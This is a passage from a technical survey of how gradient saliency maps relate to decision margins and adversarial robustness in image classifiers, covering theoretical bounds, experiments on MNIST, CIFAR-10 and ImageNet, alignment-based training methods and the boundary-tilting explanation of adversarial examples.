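Let β† = β_i − β_j be the bias term of the binarized logit. Substituting the decomposition into the linearized margin gives an exact formula, ρ̃(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩ + β†|/‖g†‖. The triangle inequality turns it into the first half of Theorem 2:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†|/‖g†‖

This has the same form as the bound for a linear classifier with a bias, with |β†|/‖g†‖ as the error term. Rearranged, it becomes

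α†(x) ≥ ρ̃(x) − |β†|/‖g†‖

Multiplying by ‖g†‖ shows that the right-hand side is positive only if the logit difference z†(x) is greater than the absolute value of the bias term, |β†|. Otherwise, the inequality holds even when the alignment is zero, however large the margin.

In one region, a network can compute the same affine function as the shifted linear classifier from earlier, yet behave quite differently elsewhere. With g† = (3, 4), β† = 24 and x = (−4, 3), the logit difference comes entirely from the bias term. The linearized margin and the error term are both 4.8, and α† is 0.

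The sign of β† also matters, although the theorem uses only its absolute value. If β† is negative, it reduces the predicted class's lead and the inner product must offset it, so the alignment is ρ̃ + |β†|/‖g†‖, which is larger than the linearized margin. A large ρ̃ can occur with low alignment only if β† is positive, because β† then gives the predicted class a lead that does not depend on the inner product.

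*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), which proposes a defence against adversarial examples, restates the theorem with a constant C in place of the error term. The error term varies, however, because |β†|/‖g†‖ changes from region to region and during training. A method that shortens the gradient without shrinking the bias term in proportion makes the error term larger, so it can raise ρ̃ without improving alignment. If C were the same for every network, by contrast, raising the linearized margin far enough would force the alignment up.

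Walker and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring |β†|/‖g†‖ to stay below a fixed limit for every rival class. Their robustness theorem also covers only the affine function at x, so it applies to ρ̃ but not to the true margin when the boundary lies outside the affine region.

The second half of Theorem 2 replaces the binarized map with the saliency map of the predicted class alone, g = ∇z_i(x):

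ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖g†/‖g†‖ − g/‖g‖‖ + |β†|/‖g†‖

The new term measures how far apart the directions of the two gradients are. If the angle between them is θ, the distance between the two unit vectors is 2 sin(θ/2), which reaches 1 at 60 degrees. For angles from 60 to 180 degrees, the new term is at least ‖x‖. Since α† cannot exceed ‖x‖, the inequality then places no constraint on α.

The three-class linear example from earlier, with weights (3, 4), (−1, 7) and (0, 0), has this problem. At (4, 3) the gradients g† = (4, −3) and g = (3, 4) are perpendicular, so the new term is 5√2 ≈ 7.07. The right-hand side is 11.87, while ρ̃ is 1.4. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be very loose, and offer them mainly to explain how alignment and linearized margin can differ.

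Theorem 3 instead moves the image, as in the linear case, to the point

ξ = x + (β†/‖g†‖²) g†

This makes ρ̃(x) exactly equal to ⟨ξ, g†⟩/‖g†‖, but in a deep network the gradient at ξ may differ from the gradient at x. With γ = ∇z_i(ξ) for the gradient of the originally predicted class at the new point, the theorem states

ρ̃(x) ≤ |⟨ξ, γ⟩|/‖γ‖ + ‖ξ‖ · ‖g†/‖g†‖ − γ/‖γ‖‖

If the network gives ξ the same label as x, the first term is α(ξ). The second term accounts for the change in gradient between x and ξ and for the switch from two logits to one.

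The point ξ is one gradient step away from x, upwards in z† if β† is positive and downwards if it is negative. The step has length |β†|/‖g†‖, the same quantity as the error term in Theorem 2, so a large bias term still matters because it puts ξ far from x. In the example with β† = 24, the step is 4.8 long, almost the length of the image, and leads from (−4, 3) to (−1.12, 6.84). Even a gradient perfectly aligned with that point would not have to resemble the original image. According to the affine function at x, a downward step also crosses the boundary whenever |β†| is greater than z†(x), so the theorem needs a separate condition on the label of ξ.

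### The same boundary with a different gradient

The bounds do not rule out a large margin with no alignment, but this could mean either that the case can occur or that the proof is too weak to exclude it. A simple pair of classifiers settles the question. The first has the logit difference f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, and the second has q(x) = ⟨w, x⟩/‖x‖. In each classifier, the two logits are plus and minus half the difference. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so the two classifiers assign the same label to every nonzero image and therefore have the same decision boundary and the same margins.

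Their gradients are very different. Differentiating q gives

∇q(x) = (1/‖x‖) · [w − (⟨w, x⟩/‖x‖²) x]

The bracket contains w with its component along x removed, so ∇q(x) is perpendicular to x at every image. For w = (3, 4) and x = (4, 3), the true margin is 4.8 for both classifiers. The first classifier's alignment is also 4.8. The second has q = 4.8 and ∇q = (−0.168, 0.224), which has length 0.28, so its alignment is 0 and its linearized margin is 4.8/0.28 ≈ 17.1. If δ is the angle between x and w, the true margin is ‖x‖·|cos δ|, but the linearized margin of q is ‖x‖·|cot δ|. As w turns towards x, the true margin approaches ‖x‖ = 5, while the linearized margin grows without limit.

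Multiplying ⟨w, x⟩ by any power of ‖x‖ gives a variant of this construction. The function ⟨w, x⟩·‖x‖^(k−1) is homogeneous of degree k, so multiplying the image by a > 0 multiplies the output by a^k. Euler's theorem then gives ⟨∇f(x), x⟩ = k f(x), so α† = kρ̃. For any nonzero image, all the classifiers in this table give the same label.

| Degree k | True margin ρ | Linearized margin ρ̃ | Alignment α |
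|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 17.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.47 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.66 | 4.98 |

A high degree of homogeneity can produce strong alignment without a large margin. With w = (4, −3), the margin and the alignment at (4, 3) are both 1.4 for degree 1. For degree 10, the margin is still 1.4, but the gradient points along (14.08, 4.56) and the alignment is 4.73. The link between margin and alignment therefore depends on how the logits scale with the input as well as on where the boundary lies.

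The labels constrain the gradient even less than these examples suggest. Multiplying a logit difference f by any positive function s leaves all labels unchanged and turns the gradient into s∇f + f∇s. The gradient keeps its direction on the boundary, where f is zero, but elsewhere the second term can point anywhere. At a point x off the boundary, choosing s(y) = exp(⟨u, y − x⟩) gives the gradient ∇f(x) + f(x)u, which can be made equal to any image by choosing u. The class probabilities at x also stay the same, because s(x) = 1.

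Training does restrict this freedom. The adversarial training loss depends on the logits at the perturbed images around x, not only on their labels, so some of these functions s would raise it. But ruling out unaligned gradients this way requires an argument about the loss, not just the margin. The architecture does not necessarily rule them out either. A ReLU network without biases always has degree 1, but one with biases can approximate q arbitrarily well on any bounded set of images that excludes a neighborhood of the origin. Theorem 1 would then assign almost all of the logit difference to the bias term.

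Some architectures contain a division like the one in q. LayerNorm, a standard layer in transformers, subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives LayerNorm's gradient, which contains the same kind of projection as ∇q, with the centred input in place of x. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that passing back through LayerNorm multiplies the inner product of a layer's values with their gradient by ε/(ε + V), where V is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With V = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 0.00001.

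If such a layer came first in an image classifier, the gradient would be almost perpendicular to the image, whatever the margin. Vision transformers add position information and biases before their first LayerNorm, so the result does not apply directly to their input pixels. Ali and colleagues repair their own explanations by treating the divisor as a constant when they compute the gradient. For q, this gives w/‖x‖, which has the same direction as w, so the alignment returns to 4.8.

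However, a loss of alignment may not be visible. The projection in ∇q removes the component of w along the image, and the length of that component relative to w is the absolute cosine between w and the image. If the cosine is 0.03, the removed component is only 3 per cent as long as w, so the maps of f and q look nearly the same even though only the map of f has any alignment.

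## What do measurements on trained networks show?

In theory, a deep network can have a large margin without an aligned gradient, so only measurement can show whether the two occur together in practice. Etmann and colleagues measured both in two series of networks, increasing the strength of the gradient penalty used in training across each series. Other researchers tested the opposite direction by training the gradient to look like an image and then attacking the network.

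### Networks with increasing gradient penalties

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with penalty weights λ from 10 to 180,000, above which the networks began to degenerate. For ImageNet, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 35 more epochs (passes through the training set) with each of seven weights from 10⁴ to 10⁷.

The margin was estimated in four ways at 1,000 validation images per network. The crudest was a line search along the loss gradient for the nearest point with a different label. Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest successful perturbation, gave tighter estimates. Any attack gives only an upper limit on the margin, since a nearer point with a different label may exist. The fourth estimate was the linearized margin ρ̃. The saliency map was the gradient of the predicted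 class's logit. The comparison used medians because the line search sometimes produced extreme values.

On both ImageNet and MNIST, networks with a larger median margin had a larger median alignment, whichever estimate of the margin Etmann and colleagues used. Alignment seemed to grow more than proportionally with the margin on ImageNet, but levelled off among the most robust networks on MNIST.

The experiment also supports using ρ̃ in place of the margin. For individual images, ρ̃ correlated strongly with the distances that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, even on ImageNet, although the condition that makes ρ̃ exact rarely holds in convolutional networks. This correlation is enough for comparing networks, though it does not make the two quantities equal.

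A stronger penalty raises both the margin and the alignment, so the trend across networks does not show that a larger margin causes alignment. The penalty may also change the gradient in other ways that make it look more like an image. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one method of making networks robust.

The ImageNet series may also cover only a modest range of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. With ReLU units, robustness barely improved and accuracy on unperturbed images fell sharply. With GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. Etmann and colleagues also used a ReLU network, but their penalty was different and their attacks were Euclidean,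 so the comparison is rough.

### One image at a time

In a linear classifier, the margin equals the alignment for each image. If a deep network behaved similarly, a plot of ρ̃ against alignment for its 1,000 images would show a clear trend. Etmann and colleagues found a strong correlation on MNIST but no visible correlation in any of their ImageNet networks.

Part of the correlation between margin and alignment on MNIST may come from the length of the image vector, ‖x‖. In a linear classifier without a bias, both equal ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the weight vector, so digits with thick strokes, which have a larger ‖x‖, tend to have large values of both. Dividing both by ‖x‖ would remove this effect.

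For ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues explain how the medians can rise together without any relation between individual images. Alignment is the absolute value of the inner product between the image and the normalised gradient. In their ImageNet network, the median of this inner product was close to zero, so the median alignment is the median absolute deviation of the inner products, a measure of their spread around zero.

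Median margin and median alignment can rise together from one network to another even if the two quantities are uncorrelated across images within each network. Suppose that five images have margins of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and inner products of 2, −1, 0, 1 and −2. The alignments are the absolute values of the inner products, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and have zero correlation with the margins. The median margin is 3 and the median alignment is 1. If a more robust network doubles every margin and every inner product, the medians become 6 and 2, but the correlation is still zero.

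A negative inner product means that the predicted logit falls when all pixel values are scaled up slightly by the same factor. Since ⟨x, ∇z_i⟩ = z_i − β_i, the bias term β_i is then larger than the logit. The saliency map can be just as readable, because a picture and its photographic negative show the same outlines.

A wider spread of inner products between gradient and image around zero is weak evidence for the margin explanation, because random gradients also have inner products centred on zero. If a random gradient were confined to a hundredth as many dimensions, and these contained nearly all of the image, its average absolute cosine with the image would be ten times as large. Photographs consist mostly of coarse, smooth patterns, so a penalty that only removed fine noise from the gradient could raise the median alignment in this way.

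### The part played by the bias term

To explain the difference between the datasets, Etmann and colleagues examined the terms of their bound ρ̃ ≤ α† + |β†|/‖g†‖, where the last term comes from the network's biases. On ImageNet, the binarized alignment α† made up less than 0.55 of the right-hand side in the least robust network and almost 0.85 in the most robust one, with the bias term making up the rest. When they replaced α† with the single-logit alignment α, which makes the bound looser, the alignment's share grew roughly sevenfold as robustness increased.

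They also compared the inner product ⟨x, g†⟩ with the whole logit difference. On ImageNet, the median size of the inner product rose from about 40 per cent of the median logit difference to almost 100 per cent. (The running text gives these percentages for MNIST, but the figure caption gives them for ImageNet, which fits the rest of the discussion.) They conjecture that the penalty makes ImageNet networks behave more like linear classifiers. Alignment would then grow both because the margin grows and because alignment becomes more closely linked to the margin, which would explain why alignment rises more than proportionally.

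These figures suggest that the link may hold for single ImageNet images after all, if one uses the binarized gradient. ρ̃ and α† can differ by at most |β†|/‖g†‖. If this is typically 18 per cent of the alignment, the two should correlate visibly across images unless the alignments hardly vary. Etmann and colleagues say their observations also hold for binarized alignment, but they plot only α. A lack of correlation between ρ̃ and α† would be hard to reconcile with a share of 0.85. The single-logit gradient can contain a pattern common to all classes, which would change α but not ρ̃.

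On MNIST, the bias term grew instead. In the weakly penalised networks, the inner product accounted for nearly all of the logit difference until the median linearized margin reached about 2.4. The ratio of the inner product to the logit difference then suddenly dropped below 0.5, and the alignment began to level off at about the same point.

The formula ρ̃ = |⟨x, g†⟩ + β†|/‖g†‖ shows why these changes would occur together. A network with ρ̃ = 2.4 and no bias term has a binarized alignment of 2.4. If ρ̃ doubles to 4.8 but the inner product now contributes only half of the logit difference, the alignment is still 2.4, and the bias term supplies all the additional margin. Etmann and colleagues suggest that a nearly linear network can solve MNIST, and that a strong penalty then increases the network's constant terms. The MNIST series shows that a gradient penalty can enlarge the margin without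 improving alignment. Srinivas and colleagues also reject a uniform relationship between robustness and perceptual alignment. They distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, each of which affects alignment differently.

### Training the gradient to look like an image

The exact formula for ρ̃ also gives a bound in the other direction:

ρ̃(x) ≥ α†(x) − |β†|/‖g†‖

Raising the binarized alignment therefore raises the linearized margin ρ̃, provided the bias part does not grow by as much. But ρ̃ only estimates the true margin, so this bound does not establish whether aligned gradients make a network robust. Several groups have tested this by training networks.

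In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) adapted the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The classifier's loss gradient replaces the produced image. A small adaptor layer adjusts the gradient's range of values, and the classifier's training loss falls when the discriminator classifies the result as a training image.

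Chan and colleagues prove that this part of the loss is lowest when the adapted gradient equals the input. However, their proof uses only the fact that gradients and images then have the same distribution. The discriminator receives one gradient or image at a time, so a classifier whose gradients reproduced the training images in a shuffled order would do equally well. The method therefore trains gradients to look like natural images but doesn't require each gradient to look like its own input, though in practice the resulting maps did resemble their inputs.

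On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced a standard network's accuracy to zero and that of Chan and colleagues' network to 15.5 per cent. Their network's accuracy was 50.0 per cent after 5 steps and 27.6 per cent after 10, so more than 20 steps would probably have reduced it further. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, reduced it to 0.26 per cent with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that succeeds on an image if any one of them does. PGD alone, with 100 steps and automatically chosen step sizes, reduced it to 2.06 per cent.

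Chan and colleagues checked their result with adversarial examples made on other networks. These reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did, so they concluded that their network's apparent robustness was not due merely to gradient masking. That may be correct, but it does not show that the network is robust, because the direct attack was too short. Their MNIST result, 98.1 per cent accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, is also doubtful, because the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison kept only 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack.

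Although the defence failed, the gradients of Chan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network visibly resemble the input photographs, and show more of each photograph than the gradients of an adversarially trained network do. A network can therefore have readable saliency maps and almost no robustness.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) computed SmoothGrad maps for the correct class's logit in an adversarially trained network and set the weaker values to zero. They then trained a new network on unperturbed images, with one loss term that rewarded alignment between its gradient and the map and another that penalised the gradient's length. Under a 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best such network had 18.78 per cent accuracy, compared with 11.23 per cent for a network trained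 with only a penalty on the gradients of all its logits.

This gain could come from copying a robust network rather than from readable gradients. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better as targets than the same robust network's plain gradients. On MNIST, at the largest ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, their network scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained ones (11.52 per cent against at most 10.94), although those had been trained against Euclidean perturbations. But the source of the map seems to matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SmoothGrad maps from a standard network, which can also show recognisable features, gave only 1.84 per cent, about the same as a robust network's maps with their pixels randomly scrambled (1.87 per cent).

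Ganz and colleagues did not use robust networks. Three of their four target directions pointed towards the class mean, an arbitrary training image of the class, and the nearest example of the class. The fourth was a diffusion model's score for images of the class minus its score for all images.

The class-mean target has a simple geometric meaning. If r_i is the mean image of class i, the prescribed direction for logit i is r_i − x. The following logit has exactly this gradient everywhere:

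z_i(x) = −½‖x − r_i‖²

A classifier with these logits chooses the class with the nearest mean. The difference between two of its logits is

z_i(x) − z_j(x) = ⟨r_i − r_j, x⟩ − ½(‖r_i‖² − ‖r_j‖²)

The terms containing ‖x‖² cancel, so the boundary between the classes is flat and halfway between their means. Its gradient is r_i − r_j, the centroid direction, which does not depend on x. The predicted class's own gradient is the class mean minus the image, so the image appears with a negative sign. Success with this target is therefore evidence that gradients should point from one class to another, not that they should resemble the input.

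Ganz and colleagues report 81.41 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which such a crude rule could hardly reach, so a trained network meets the target only partly. Their networks still withstood AutoAttack far better than standard ones. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, at which standard networks keep almost no accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy, under the same attack, of an adversarially trained network from the same study with the same architecture but no alignment term. The architectures differ between studies, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

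| Study | Target of the gradient | Attack | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | passes for a real image | PGD, 20 steps | 93.9 | 15.5 | 45.9 |
| The same, tested by Croce and Hein | passes for a real image | AutoAttack | 93.79 | 0.26 | – |
| Noack and colleagues | map from a robust network | PGD, 40 steps | 78.97 | 18.78 | 38.4 |
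| Ganz and colleagues | towards one image of the class | AutoAttack | 79.46 | 13.50 | 37.59 |
| Ganz and colleagues | towards the class mean | AutoAttack | 81.41 | 11.24 | 37.59 |
| Ganz and colleagues | diffusion model | AutoAttack | 78.56 | 23.97 | 37.59 |

The results were stronger against Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5. The class mean reached 47.25 per cent and the diffusion target 55.39, compared with 60.82 for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, both targets outperformed adversarial training, with 58.90 and 65.96 per cent against about 46. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they reached 19.21 and 25.21 per cent, compared with 2.37 for a standard network. Ganz and colleagues also varied the weight of the alignment term and found that networks with better-aligned gradients, as judged by eye, were more robust.

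Other studies also report that training gradients towards different targets improves robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training gradients to concentrate on the edges in an image makes networks considerably more robust on the full ImageNet. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) reports that networks are less vulnerable to attack after their maps are trained to align with the object. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, whose work Noack and colleagues discuss, improved two-class networks by training the gradient to point towards the nearest example of the other class. The method in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) limits how much a network's explanations change under attack, so it concerns the stability of a map more than its resemblance to an image.

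### Turning the gradient or shortening it

Etmann and colleagues themselves proposed a training term to increase alignment, but warned that it might make networks robust for another reason. The term is

λ(‖x‖²‖∇z_i‖² − ⟨x, ∇z_i⟩²) = λ‖x‖²‖∇z_i‖² sin²δ

where δ is the angle between image and gradient. It is zero when they are parallel, but a network can also lower it by shortening the gradient. For x = (4, 3) and the gradient (4, −3), the bracket is 625 − 49 = 576. Turning the gradient to (3, 4) reduces it to 49. Halving the gradient's length reduces it to 144 and leaves the cosine at 0.28. If the network keeps its logit differences while their gradients become shorter, the linearized margin grows, so any gain in robustness could come from length alone.

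The scrambled maps of Noack and colleagues help separate the two effects. Scrambling a target keeps all its values but destroys the picture, and the penalty on the gradient's length stays in place. The next table compares accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The last column shows how much of the improvement over standard training remains after scrambling.

| Test | Standard training (%) | Scrambled map (%) | Intact map (%) | Part remaining (%) |
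|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.2 | 9.32 | 54.36 | 66.92 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, limit 4/255 | 0.74 | 29.19 | 46.64 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 14.25 | 13 |

Most of the improvement against weaker attacks therefore does not require a meaningful picture. But shorter gradients cannot explain the rest. When Noack and colleagues scrambled a larger fraction of the pixels on MNIST, the gradients became shorter but the networks became less robust. Penalizing the gradients of all logits also produced shorter gradients and less robust networks than training with intact maps.

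Penalizing only the length of the gradient can make an ImageNet classifier robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a vision network with smooth activation functions, on unperturbed images with an ℓ1 penalty on gradient length. It kept 51.58 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255, compared with 56.12 per cent after adversarial training and zero after standard training. Its loss gradients resembled both the input images and the gradients of the adversarially trained network. Because penalizing length alone produced both robustness and readable gradients, it is hard to attribute any robustness gained under a combined penalty on length and alignment to the alignment term.

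The same objection does not apply to Ganz and colleagues' cosine term, because it does not depend on the gradient's length, although training could still shorten the gradients indirectly. Together with the AutoAttack results, this makes their experiments the best evidence that changing the direction of gradients can make a network robust.

They illustrate the effect with points on a straight line in a plane, x₂ = 2x₁, where clusters from two classes alternate. The centres of neighbouring clusters are 20√5 ≈ 44.7 apart, so a boundary perpendicular to the line and halfway between them would be about 22.4 from each. They compare a standard network with one trained to point its gradients towards the nearest example of each class. Both labelled every unperturbed test point correctly. Under Euclidean perturbations of up to 15, the standard network's accuracy fell to zero and the other's fell to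 75.5 per cent. The standard network's boundary ran close alongside the data, so moving a point a short distance off the line was enough to cross the boundary.

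## How does a tilted decision boundary produce noisy gradients?

When a decision boundary runs close alongside the data, as in Ganz and colleagues' example, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the classes differ. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) attributed adversarial examples to such boundaries. In a linear classifier, the smallest adversarial perturbation lies along the gradient, so their explanation also applies to saliency maps, although they did not set out to explain them.

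### Why high dimension is not enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed a simpler explanation of adversarial examples in 2014. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε, with the same sign as its weight, changes the output by εmn. With enough pixels, many invisible changes therefore add up to a large change in the output. They concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

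Tanay and Griffin object that the output also grows with n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the change stays the same relative to the output. They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers whose boundary leaves as wide a gap as possible to the nearest training images. They trained one SVM to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST at 28 by 28 pixels, and another to do the same on digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both sets. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. The perturbation grew by a factor of 6.7, while the image vector grew by about 200/28 ≈ 7.1. The changes were equally visible at both sizes, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

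Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so enlarging the digits adds dimensions but not much content. The result is compatible with the earlier calculation that a random gradient has a smaller cosine with the image in higher dimensions, because the SVM's gradient is not random, even on the enlarged digits.

Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of 100 by 100 images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Moving a black-sided image along the gradient turns its right half grey at the boundary and then white, which makes it a genuine member of the other class.

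Their remaining objection is that the changes that fool a linear classifier look different from those that fool a deep network. Fooling a linear classifier on MNIST takes visible, smooth changes that look like the average 3 minus the average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet network, are nearly invisible and look like static. Linearity alone predicts neither the size nor the appearance of these perturbations.

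### Adversarial strength is an angle

Let a linear classifier have a weight vector c of length 1, and let d(x) be the signed distance from x to its boundary. Reflecting x in the boundary gives the mirror image

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

Tanay and Griffin define a classifier as free of adversarial examples if this reflection turns each class into the other, as it does with the black and white halves. Real classes rarely satisfy such a strict condition, so they measure the departure from it at the mean images i and j of the two classes. The adversarial strength for the first class is

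s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖)

It is zero if the mirror image of i is j, and approaches 90 degrees as the boundary moves closer to i.

Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between i and j. Let R be half the distance between them, and let δ be the angle between c and the centroid direction j − i. Tanay and Griffin call δ the deviation angle. The distance from i to the boundary is R cos δ, so i is 2R cos δ from its mirror image m(i). The line from m(i) to j is parallel to the boundary and has length 2R sin δ. The ratio of these lengths is tan δ, so s = δ. If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint, the class whose mean is nearer the boundary has the stronger adversarial examples.

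The distance R cos δ is the margin of the mean image. This is the two-image identity from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, applied to the class means. For a given pair of classes, a strong adversarial example, a small margin at the mean and a gradient far from the centroid direction are therefore three descriptions of the same fact.

### Tilting the boundary

A deviation angle close to 90 degrees need not reduce accuracy. Start with the centroid classifier, whose unit weight vector b points along the centroid direction, and place the origin at the midpoint of the means. Then rotate the weights by an angle θ towards a perpendicular direction z:

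c = cos θ · b + sin θ · z

The signed distance becomes cos θ ⟨b, x⟩ + sin θ ⟨z, x⟩. If no image has a component along z, the second term is zero. Every image then keeps its label as long as θ is below 90 degrees, but its margin shrinks by the factor cos θ.

If the images vary slightly along z, tilting changes a few labels. Let the data follow a normal distribution centred on the origin, with variance v_z along z and v_b along b. Tanay and Griffin show that tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this fraction of the labels:

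(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v_b) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_b) · tan θ₁)]

With v_b = 1 and v_z = 0.000001, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels but reduces the margin at the class mean from 0.99R to 0.16R.

At 81 degrees the weight vector is 0.16b + 0.99z, so its saliency map shows mainly z, with a faint trace of b, the difference between the classes. Images vary least along directions made of fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next, and these directions look like static. Tilting therefore explains both the noisy map and the small margin.

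### What regularisation does to the tilt

Tanay and Griffin compare classifiers by deviation angle and error rate, and divide adversarial examples into three types:

- **Type 0** affects the centroid classifier itself.
- **Type 1** affects classifiers that deviate from the centroid direction by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does. The deviation can pay for itself in accuracy.
- **Type 2** affects classifiers that deviate further. Another classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

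To see when the last type arises, they replaced 5 per cent of their half-noise images with pure noise. No classifier can then have an expected error rate below 2.5 per cent, because it can only guess at the corrupted images. A suitably regularised SVM, which is allowed to misclassify some training images, deviated from the centroid direction by only 3 degrees. An SVM without regularisation fitted every training image and deviated by 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, as with GoogLeNet, even though the classifier was linear.

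The unregularised SVM maximises the margin of the training image closest to the boundary. In this test it did so by finding a direction that separated the corrupted images, which brought the boundary close to the ordinary ones. Enlarging the smallest margin can thus shrink the typical margin, which is the one the geometric explanation of saliency maps concerns.

Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest level to 83 degrees at the weakest, and the test error was lowest in between. They also sorted the directions perpendicular to the centroid direction by the variance of the training images along each one. With moderate regularisation, the perpendicular part of the weights lay mainly along high-variance directions. At the three weakest levels, it moved towards low-variance directions and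 the weights came to resemble static, while the training error fell towards zero and the test error rose. The SVM put no weight on directions with zero variance, since these cannot help it fit the training images, but gradient descent from random initial weights can leave some weight there.

Based on these results, Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting causes a nonlinear form of tilting in deep networks, and that this tilting produces adversarial examples. They had no direct evidence for this, and admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively.

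### A tilt that improves accuracy

Overfitting is not the only possible cause. Consider two equally common classes of two-pixel images with means (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). Within each class the pixels vary independently and normally, with variances of 0.09 and 0.0001, so their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.01. If μ is the first mean and Σ the covariance matrix, the most accurate rule has the weights

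Σ⁻¹μ = (1/0.09, 0.01/0.0001) ≈ (11.1, 100)

A rule with weights w and no bias has an error rate of Φ(−⟨w, μ⟩/√(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The class mean is 3.48 standard deviations from the boundary for the most accurate rule and 3.33 for the centroid rule.

| Rule | Weights | Deviation angle | Error (%) | Margin at the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (11.1, 100) | 83° | 0.025 | 0.12 |
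| Centroid | (1, 0.01) | 0° | 0.043 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 added to both variances | (10, 0.99) | 5° | 0.042 | 1.00 |

The second pixel alone would identify the class correctly 84 per cent of the time. By relying on it, the most accurate rule avoids about 18 errors in 100,000 images but cuts the margin to an eighth. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, this rule's adversarial examples are type 1, even though its deviation angle is 83 degrees. They allow for this, and note that type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems.

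The shortest perturbation from (1, 0.01) to the boundary ends at about (0.987, −0.110). There the second pixel is ten standard deviations beyond the mean of the other class, so the point looks like neither class. The second pixel is informative about the class within the range of the data, but the linear rule extrapolates that relationship far outside the range.

A similar tilt can arise by chance. Suppose we replace the second pixel with 100 pixels that have the same variance but a mean of zero in both classes, so they carry no information. A learner knows the variances and estimates the means from 100 images per class. For each useless pixel, half the difference between the two estimated means is typically off by 0.01/√200 ≈ 0.0007, and dividing by the variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 7. Together the 100 useless weights have a length of about 71, against a weight of about 11 on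 the useful pixel, so the saliency map is mostly random numbers. The gradient is 81 degrees from the centroid direction and the margin is about 0.16, but the error rises only from 0.043 to 0.056 per cent.

Adding independent noise to each pixel remedies both causes. In the two-pixel example, noise of variance 0.01 hardly affects the first variance but makes the second about a hundred times larger. The best weights for the noisy data are then (1/0.1, 0.01/0.0101) ≈ (10, 0.99), as in the last row of the table.

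The reverse operation, dividing each pixel by its standard deviation, creates tilt. It moves the first class mean to (3.33, 1), and even the centroid rule for the rescaled images has weights (11.1, 100) when converted back to the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin saw this effect on MNIST. Regularised SVMs trained on individually rescaled pixels had a test error of 1.2 per cent but deviated by about 86 degrees. Rescaling the principal components of the data to equal variance gave an error of 1.5 per cent and a deviation of 90 degrees, with adversarial perturbations about 10⁻¹⁸ long. Regularisation therefore limits tilt only if it measures distance in the original pixels.

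### Fragile information in real images

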